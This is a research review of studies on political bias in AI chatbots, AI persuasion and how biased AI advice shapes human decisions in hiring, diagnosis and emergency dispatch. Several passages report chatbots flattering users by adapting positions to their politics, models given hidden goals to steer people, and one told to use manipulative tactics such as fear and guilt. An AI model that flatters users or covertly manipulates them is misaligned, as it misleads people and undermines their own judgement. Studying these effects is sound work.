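Three of the models in the table gave opposite answers to people with opposite views. A test that averages such answers would rate the model as centrist. For example, if a model's reply to a liberal scores 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and its reply to a conservative scores 8, the average is 5, even though neither user received a balanced answer.

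Timoneda tested whether models adapt their positions to a user's politics. Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems and revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk. They then asked about one of five topics and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but it did not adopt their views. Grok moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers, and it did the same on gun control, which the user had not mentioned earlier. Grok 3, an earlier version, had adapted its position on abortion to liberals as well as conservatives.

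Most of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking, but all six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Since they were clearly able to agree with people, this suggests their restraint on political topics comes from how companies build them.

Excluding refusals can skew this kind of test. If Timoneda had discarded them as missing data, almost all of Claude's remaining answers on abortion would have come from conversations with strong conservatives. The language of the question can also affect whether a system answers. A study Timoneda cites found that Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian and 19 per cent when asked in English.

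*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with prompts that stated the user's belief before asking a yes-or-no question, on subjects from abortion to the angles of a triangle. The answers tended to shift towards the stated belief, even on factual subjects.

### Products and programming interfaces

Pradhan and colleagues and The Washington Post sent many or all of their questions through programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send text directly to a model. Most people use products such as the ChatGPT website, where the company adds a system prompt, filters and other features. A model can behave differently in these products than it does through an API.

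*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user expressed delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, through the API as on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and the website was worse, so researchers can't correct for the difference by assuming that one route is always worse.

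Behaviour through the API also changed over time. In tests from August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the model of the same name showed much more helpful than harmful behaviour. The tests used only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route and did not measure political lean, but results that can reverse within two months should be reported with their test dates.

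Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also found a gap in a larger comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot interface. On nine standard tests, including one for social bias and one for sycophancy, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding copies of the companies' system prompts circulating online did not reliably close the gap. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model their website uses. The average gap is too small to suggest that API tests are useless, but an API result is weak evidence of what a particular product will do.

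### ChatGPT accounts before the midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examines the answers people get through their own ChatGPT accounts. It covers 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote through each participant's account. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on, so that the answer could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. The results are preliminary, and the numbers may change as the researchers refine their methods.

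ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary, so answers with and without memory would differ somewhat by chance. Comparing the two answers given without memory measured the size of this chance difference. Two models from different companies, which were not told whether memory was on, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. That is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by one point. The models that rated the answers flagged an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

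The personalised slant was therefore real but slight. It ran in both political directions, so it would tend to confirm what users already think rather than move them all to the left. The audit compared answers with memory on and off, so it could not detect any left lean that ChatGPT shows to everyone. Turning memory off does not remove all personalisation, because models can often still see a user's name and general location. Participants had agreed to install an extension that sent questions the researchers had chosen, and their own questions might have produced more or less slant.

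### How many people see political answers

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8 per cent, in a Pew Research survey, to 40 per cent, in a survey for the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. These figures correspond to about 21 million and 106 million of the country's roughly 265 million adults. The Center for Information Technology Policy attributes the range to differences in question wording. In a March 2026 survey that Schaul cites, few Americans used AI directly to understand politics, but nearly half used it at least occasionally for news.

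Many of the people in the higher estimate may never have received an answer that could show a political lean. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* reports that political conversations with AI are mostly practical. A chatbot's answer about how to fill in a government form, for example, is unlikely to favour a particular view on taxation.

Other people read political text from a model without asking for it, for example when a friend has edited a post with AI. Search engines reach even more people, and 65 per cent of Americans say they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Chatbots also now search the web to answer many political questions, so the lean of those answers depends partly on the pages the model finds. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the midterms. OpenAI left web search out of its political-bias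 test, and Wang and colleagues switched it off where they could.

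## Whether a shift in opinion lasts and changes what people do

An AI-written answer can change someone's opinion without changing anything they do. Suppose a chatbot argues that a city should spend more on buses. A reader might agree in a survey, say they intend to support a local campaign, tick a box for it during a paid experiment, or give it money they could have kept. Researchers often call all four of these influence, but they involve very different levels of commitment. Answering a survey requires giving up nothing. A stated intention is a prediction about oneself, and people often fail to follow through. A choice in an experiment is a real action, though the stakes may be imaginary. Donating means giving up real money, and other actions can mean giving up time or privacy. The co-writing and chatbot experiments mostly measured only survey answers.

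### Survey answers

Summaries in search results reach people who never ask a chatbot about a public issue. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary gave opinions closer to its side, by *d* = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms. The steered writing assistants moved opinion about as much in 2023.

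The researchers also asked about support for related public policies, where the effect was less consistent. Summaries of harms moved support towards the summary's position (*d* = 0.23), but summaries of benefits had no detectable effect. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes (*d* = 0.17 for harms and 0.10 for benefits, though the result for benefits could be due to chance). The move had no detectable effect on policy support or on what people said they would do. A search company would therefore probably not reduce its summaries' influence much by moving them further down the page.

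A changed survey answer can also mean either that someone switched sides or that they only became more or less sure. To separate the two, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The slider ran from 0 to 100 and could not be set to 50, so everyone had to take a side. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also changed how sure people were, but persuaded fewer of them to switch sides, and only a switch would change a yes-or-no decision such as a vote. In a surprising number of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which position it took.

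### Stated intentions

Xu's participants also said how likely they were to act on the health issues. Summaries of harms shifted these intentions by *d* = 0.21, somewhat less than they shifted attitudes. The estimate for summaries of benefits was 0.09, which could be due to chance. Summaries of harms had a detectable effect on intentions only among people who trusted AI more.

Sycophantic chatbots can change how people intend to treat others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot did not flatter them. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The harm would fall partly on people who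 never used the chatbot, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology. But the experiments measured willingness rather than behaviour, and someone unwilling to apologise on the day of the survey may still do so a week later.

The most detailed evidence on voting intentions comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They instructed models to argue for a candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish elections of 2024 and 2025, then asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, people whose model argued for Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose her than people whose model argued for Donald Trump, who were in turn 2.2 points more likely to choose him. The equivalent differences were larger in Canada (8.4 and 9.8 points for the two main candidates)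 and Poland (9.5 and 6.3 points).

These figures measure the gap between two opposed campaigns, so they overstate what one campaign's chatbot would achieve. In the United States, the models gained Harris 2.1 points and Trump 1.4 over people's earlier answers. In Canada, the model arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, gained him 7.2 points by the same measure when it could use facts and evidence, but only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid them.

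The American conversations also affected how likely people said they were to vote at all. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump model rated their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked to a pro-Harris model, and the difference between matching and opposing models was almost the same for Harris supporters. Most of the difference came from people who had been less than certain to vote, among whom it was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. In Canada, however, talking to a model that favoured their candidate had no overall effect on whether supporters intended to vote.

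A chatbot can help a candidate by winning over opponents or by encouraging supporters to vote. A survey of only which candidate people prefer would miss the second effect. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). They had also agreed to talk to it, whereas a voter at home can end the conversation.

### Choices with imaginary or modest stakes

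Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, measured both opinions and choices in the same people. They randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the two slanted versions by adding hidden text to every message. The neutral version declined to take a side on 76 per cent of the items in a political questionnaire, compared with 6 per cent for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

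In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after using the model to learn about them. Conservatives tended to support one topic (for example, covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage), and liberals tended to support the other (for example, the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against wildlife trafficking). Most people used the model like a search engine. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's opinion.

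The slanted models still shifted participants' opinions. On the conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative model had odds of a larger shift to the right about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral one. The liberal model moved both parties to the left, but the conservative model had no detectable effect on Republicans, many of whom already agreed with it.

On the liberal topics, the conservative model reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, with odds of lower support about four times those in the neutral group. The liberal model did no better than the neutral one, because the neutral model had also moved both parties in a liberal direction. That shift could come from a liberal lean the model has without being instructed to. But the experiment had no group that learned about the topics without a model, and a plain description of a wildlife protection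 law may be enough to make people like it.

In the second task, each participant played a mayor and decided how to divide spare funds between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They submitted a first budget to the model, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

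| | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are changes from people's first budgets, and some would have happened anyway. The comparison with the neutral group gives firm evidence of an effect on education and veterans' services among the Democrats, and on education and public safety among the Republicans. The Republicans' small cut to veterans' services could be due to chance.

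The conservative model's replies focused more on security and the liberal model's more on fairness, but the two did not use noticeably different persuasive techniques. About half the participants asked for the model's opinion on the budget, which makes agreement more likely. About 54 per cent of the people with a slanted model noticed the slant. They appeared to shift as much as the others, although the sample was too small to be sure.

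The budget task is better evidence of influence on decisions than a survey answer, because participants had to take money from one service to fund another. But the budget was hypothetical, and a real mayor who had to answer to parents for cutting school funding might have checked the advice or ignored it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, and gave them choices that seemed to have real consequences. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Two groups talked to steered models with the same hidden goal, such as building support for the policy. The researchers instructed one model not to deceive and told the other to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The control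 group turned over cards with arguments for one side, so the study compared slanted conversation with slanted reading.

Participants then made two choices. The petition, the donation and the other offers were not real, but the researchers told participants this only afterwards. When choosing, they believed that a donation, an investment or a supplement trial would use part of their bonus. The table shows the share who accepted each offer, calculated from the published counts.

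| Choice | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition on the model's side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donate to a group on the model's side | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Consult a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Stake a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Consult a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Give up part of a bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

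The differences were larger than chance would explain only for the petition and the investment. For the model without manipulative instructions, however, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both the petition and the donation, so the results don't show that a model can get people to sign but not to donate. Far fewer people donated, which made that estimate less precise, and its interval (0.98 to 1.58) just includes no effect.

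The conversations with the model may have produced more petition signatures than the cards by changing more people's opinions, without making anyone more willing to act on the opinion they held. Everyone received a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if that opinion agreed with the model or the cards. Among people who started on the opposite side, 46 per cent switched after talking to the model without manipulative instructions, and 31 per cent switched after reading the cards.

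Manipulation added little to the model's effect on what people did. The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30 per cent of its responses about public policy, compared with 9 per cent for the other model, but the two were about equally effective at getting people to sign or donate. Neither model was detectably better than the cards at getting people to spend money on supplements. However, the cards in the health task looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive on this subject. This result is therefore limited evidence about health advice in general.

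### Acts with a cost

Two of the studies that measured real acts came from a group at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to a model for about seven minutes. The researchers told most of the models to persuade people to sign a real petition, without revealing this aim. The petitions covered subjects such as electoral reform, nuclear weapons and pig welfare. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject.

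The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations in the first experiment, by an average of 8 pence per person. These are small acts, but the people who signed gave their names to a political cause when they could easily have declined.

Across the different versions of the model, effects on support for the petition and on signing it were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support, but in the second experiment it raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Asking people to make a concrete plan to sign raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

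Those correlations are uncertain because they rest on only 15 and 8 versions of the model. By the standard formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The results for different kinds of participant are more informative. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. That fits the American election experiment, in which models made existing supporters more likely to say they would vote.

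Biased output can therefore change what people do without first changing what they think. A model that reminds only one side's supporters to act could affect an outcome while opinion polls stay flat. The sceptics rely mostly on measures of opinion, which would miss such an effect. An effect on outcomes is only a possibility, however, because the models in these experiments had instructions to ask for a signature. An ordinary chatbot that describes one side of a debate more warmly does not usually ask the user to sign anything.

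*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected donations for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked by text to one of the canvassers or to the AI, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a conversation about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

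Donors in that experiment gave real money, but they had received it from the researchers minutes earlier, and it went to a well-known charity that few people object to. An experiment of this kind can show that a steered model is good at fundraising, but not whether a model could persuade someone to pay for a cause they dislike.

Outside the laboratory, where readers can scroll past a text, making it more persuasive does not always lead to more action. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined a real petition site before and after it offered users an AI writing tool. In a sample of 417 petitions, the average score for persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12, but the petitions did no better. Better-written petitions had tended to do better before the tool was introduced, but afterwards this relationship weakened or reversed. One possible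 reason is that good writing stopped being a sign of a committed organiser once anyone could produce it with a click. The tool helped people write for causes they had chosen, so the study did not test the effect of biased output.

### How quickly the effects fade

Even a brief change of opinion can matter. A signature stays on a petition after the signer loses interest, and a voter needs to hold an opinion only until polling day. Most other harms, such as a lasting prejudice or a general shift in public opinion, occur only if the change persists for months.

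The shortest-lived effect appeared in the only experiment here that didn't instruct the models to favour a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Participants wrote their first piece alone. For the second, most could talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending a decision or promoting any value. Everyone then wrote a third piece without a model. After each piece, participants completed a questionnaire about which values matter most to them.

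All three models led participants to give more weight to personal concerns, especially achievement and status, relative to their obligations to others. Immediately after the conversation, the shift was between *d* = 0.37 and 0.51 compared with the control group. By the end of the third task, it had almost disappeared.

A conversation with no assigned direction influenced people, and the effect was at least as large as that of the steered writing assistants in 2023. However, it disappeared within one more task. The researchers point to earlier work in psychology, which found that a recently encountered idea affects judgement only briefly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer could be affected if they decide on the spot, but the effect may have disappeared if they wait until the next morning. The questionnaire does not show whether any decision changed, and the researchers found no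 sign that people's advice had become more alike.

The effects of deliberate argument last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute conversations with a steered chatbot shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month after GPT-4o had argued with participants about British politics. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on Lin's American experiment, about a third of the effect in that experiment remained after a month.

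The longest follow-up is from the contests between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants about the same political issues again. The effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

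| Experiment | Had researchers told the model to persuade? | Time since conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, value priorities | No | One further task | Nothing detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British politics | Yes | One month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American election | Yes | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contests with human persuaders | Yes | Five to ten months | About 14% |

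The loss seems to slow down over time. Suppose the 12.9-point effect had kept losing 60 per cent of its remaining strength every month, roughly the rate in the one-month studies. Even at the shortest interval, five months, the effect would have been

12.9 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.13 points,

which is below the whole interval that the researchers found. The studies used different models and different people, so the calculation is rough. But it suggests that most of a shift disappears early and a small part stays. The averages can't reveal whether everyone kept a little of the change or a few people kept all of it. A few people who changed their minds for good would be easier to reconcile with the lasting effects on belief in conspiracy theories.

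The effect that remained months later is further evidence against demand effects, since few people would still remember which side a chatbot had taken in a paid survey.

The effect on behaviour faded more completely than the effect on opinion. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants had another chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

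None of this evidence covers what happens when people talk to the same chatbot every week. The closest test so far is the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, which found no sign that shifts in opinion build up with repeated persuasion.

### Votes and long-term conduct

Researchers had steered the models in every experiment above that measured a signature, a donation, a budget or a voting intention, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary assistants. The closest results for unsteered models are the brief change in values, the leftward movement with Fisher's neutral model, and the small shifts on Biden and on feminism. These all come from questionnaires completed soon after the conversation.

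None of the studies here has observed a real vote. Lin and colleagues recorded how people said they would vote if the election were held that day, and Velez and colleagues treated an opinion as a vote. Ballots are secret, so researchers cannot check how any individual voted. Turnout is easier to check because American states keep public records of who voted, and a researcher could compare those records for people randomly assigned to different chatbots. None of these experiments has followed people's conduct long enough to see whether they joined a party, changed their spending or treated someone differently a year later.

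Research on television shows what such evidence might look like. One study that Fisher and colleagues cite estimated that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3 and 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. The channel reached some American towns before others, so researchers could compare the towns' election results. The main chatbots became available across the country at once, which rules out that comparison. Researchers would need another source of variation, such as an update that changes a model's political lean for some users before others, and only the companies know when that happens.

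## Whether biased advice about people carries over into later judgements

Unlike a voter or donor, a recruiter who follows a biased recommendation is deciding something for somebody else. An applicant may lose an interview even if the recruiter's opinions never change. This is allocative harm through a human decision-maker, and it can happen while the advice is still on the screen. Biased advice could also do harm later, if people who have worked with it repeat its errors when working alone. To detect this, researchers have to examine judgements people make before seeing each piece of advice, or after the advice has stopped.

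### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a machine and back. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so choosing either answer more than half the time showed a bias.

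1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each. They answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, and the bias shrank as they practised.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. On 300 new sets, again half of them sad, it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.
3. Another 50 people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were now "more sad" 56 per cent of the time on average, and 61 per cent in the final block.

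The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, so guessing the more common answer was often its best option. The researchers checked this with two artificial sets of labels, both 53 per cent "more sad". The network's bias stayed at three points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were random. Past hiring decisions are also inconsistent, since managers often disagree about the same applicant, so a network trained on them could exaggerate a slight prejudice in the same way.

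Participants changed their answer in about 33 per cent of trials when the network disagreed with them and in 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Their first answers also drifted towards the network's judgements of faces, which is more worrying because they gave those answers before seeing the network's answer in each trial.

Human partners had less effect than the network. People who saw another person's answers switched in 11 per cent of disagreements, and their first answers did not drift. Part of the difference lay in what participants believed. They switched in 32 per cent of disagreements when the researchers passed off human answers as an AI's, and in 17 per cent when the researchers passed off the network's answers as a person's. First answers drifted in both of these groups, though less than when people knew they were working with the network. The researchers did not train a second network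 on participants' more biased answers, so whether the bias would keep growing is unknown.

That network was a classifier, which sorts pictures and cannot produce them. Another experiment used simple programmed rules. Participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and a rule that overstated the share by 25 points on average raised their estimates by about two points. A rule that was always right made them more accurate, and by Glickman and Sharot's measures it influenced them as much as the biased rule did, although participants thought the accurate rule had influenced them more.

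Only the last of the three main experiments used a generative model, and it made images, not text. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces that differed in race and gender, viewed some of the AI images for a second and a half each, and then chose again. White men's share of the choices rose from 32 to 38 per cent, but did not rise among people who viewed abstract patterns instead. Participants made this second judgement about people after the biased output had gone. However, they were guessing who holds a job, not deciding who should get it, and they made the second round of guesses straight after seeing the images.

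### Advice that follows a stereotype and advice that reverses it

Few people have a prior opinion about the average mood of 12 faces, but many hold stereotypes about men and women. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested how advice affects these stereotypes. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose the traits that best fitted their first impression of each. Each trait had a rating from an earlier study for how strongly people link it with men or women. Without advice, participants tended to choose male-linked traits for men and female-linked traits for women.

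Participants then judged new faces with what they believed was an AI's help. In the first two experiments, the supposed AI highlighted two traits that the researchers had picked. In the others, participants read short character descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written around three such traits. Stereotyped advice made participants' choices more stereotyped in every experiment. When the advice always contradicted the stereotype, their bias reversed, and they chose more male-typed traits for women than for men.

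The reversal occurred because participants followed the advice they received, just as others had followed stereotyped advice, and not because they were correcting a bias. Participants did not compensate for stereotyped advice by judging against the stereotype in any of the four experiments.

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against a stereotype influences people less than advice that supports it. In the second experiment, participants' choices contained 46 per cent of the bias built into the stereotyped advice and 29 per cent of the bias built into the opposite advice. These figures include the stereotyping that people started with, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. If both kinds of advice had moved people by 37.5 per cent of the built-in bias, a starting bias equal to 8.5 per cent of it would have produced the same gap. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, the gap was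 smaller and could have been due to chance.

Neutral advice, meaning descriptions built on traits that people link with neither sex, removed the stereotyping in the third experiment, but some remained in the fourth. GPT-3.5 had to use the traits word for word as far as possible in the third experiment. In the fourth it could paraphrase them, and participants chose the neutral traits less often.

Participants could learn almost nothing about a stranger's character from a photograph, so they had little reason to reject any suggestion. The advice also stayed in view while they chose, so the experiments measured how far they followed it, but not what they would have done the next day.

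### Errors that continued after the advice stopped

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, were the first to keep measuring participants' judgements after withdrawing the advice. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue that contained dark and light cells. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly, but it was always wrong about samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones, which people without the AI seldom got wrong.

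Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The paper is mainly about warnings, but one group used the AI without being told that it could make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong.

| Experiment | While the AI gave advice | After it was switched off | People who had not used the AI |
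|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment | 35% | 24% | 6% |

The error also spread to new cases. In the third 2023 experiment, participants judged five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule could not classify them. Participants who had already used the AI put an average of 3.7 of the five in the category its errors favoured, compared with 2.7, close to an even split, among those who had not yet used it.

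Neither practice nor noticing the AI's mistakes gave much protection. In the same experiment, the error rate of people who first did the task alone rose from 7 to 37 per cent when the AI was switched on. About 81 per cent of all participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Some may have decided that its answer reflected an exception to the rule, which would also explain why they kept applying that answer afterwards.

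The effect replicates, but the replication is by the same two researchers and uses the same task. The drift in first answers that Glickman and Sharot found is independent evidence that people learn a machine's bias. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen a model's predictions, which hints at the same effect in real medicine. But the tissue experiments tested people within minutes, on coloured cells, with no real patients at stake. They show that an error can outlast the advice, but not whether a recruiter would carry a prejudice from one employer's software into the next job.

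### Choosing whom to interview

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found that some language models discriminated in a simulated screening of job applications, especially against Black men. Many employers have a person make the final choice, and Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that person would undo the bias.

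The researchers analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 Americans. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the experimental group. The researchers matched these four for quality and signalled race through names and memberships. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and they discarded decisions that included him. Anyone who chose three of the four matched candidates had to favour one racial group over the other.

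Participants made their first decision alone and the rest with simulated recommendations. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed them. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

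| Advice | Share of recommendations for white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely in favour of white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, which is closest to the bias of real models, people followed it almost exactly. They reliably departed from it only when its bias was extreme, and then only slightly. The pattern was the same for low-paid jobs.

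These percentages describe shortlists, but they also imply something about each applicant. A shortlist with more white candidates has room for one of the two others, while a shortlist with fewer has room for both. With no advice, each qualified non-white applicant therefore had about a 75 per cent chance of an interview. When the advice severely favoured white candidates, the chance was

0.904 × 0.5 + 0.096 × 1 ≈ 0.55,

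while a white applicant's chance rose from 75 to 95 per cent.

Taking an implicit association test before the screening task, rather than after it, may have made participants' choices less stereotyped. The test measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with words or pictures for high and low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Among people who took it first, choices shifted by about 13 per cent away from the usual stereotypes. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The finding is a reason for further research more than evidence that the test works as a remedy.

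Participants who called the advice unimportant moved by only 4 per cent on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotype, but by 49 per cent when equally severe bias ran against it. They may have recognised only the familiar prejudice. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people who believe an AI has not influenced them may be right about only some of its biases.

Deferring to the advice was easy in this experiment because the four candidates were equally good, so following it never meant turning down someone better. A recruiter might resist advice that did. Participants were also online volunteers choosing among fictional applicants, though the researchers found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. Evidence from real firms is scarce. "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible," the senior author, Aylin Caliskan, said in the University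 of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

### Sending the police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* that the effect of biased advice depended on its wording. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

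One group received no advice, and the others received advice from a version of GPT-2. The researchers had biased one version by training it further on just 2,000 short sentences, after which it suggested calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants saw advice worded as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag marking the call for risk of violence, or no flag.

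The table shows the odds of calling the police for a Black man relative to a white man, and for a man described as Muslim relative to one whose religion the summary left out. A value of 1 means equal treatment.

| | Clinicians: Black men | Clinicians: Muslim men | Others: Black men | Others: Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
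| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for the biased instruction differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. If clinicians would call the police for 40 per cent of white men, odds 1.54 times as high mean they would call the police for about 51 per cent of Black men in the same situation. Clinical training gave no significant protection.

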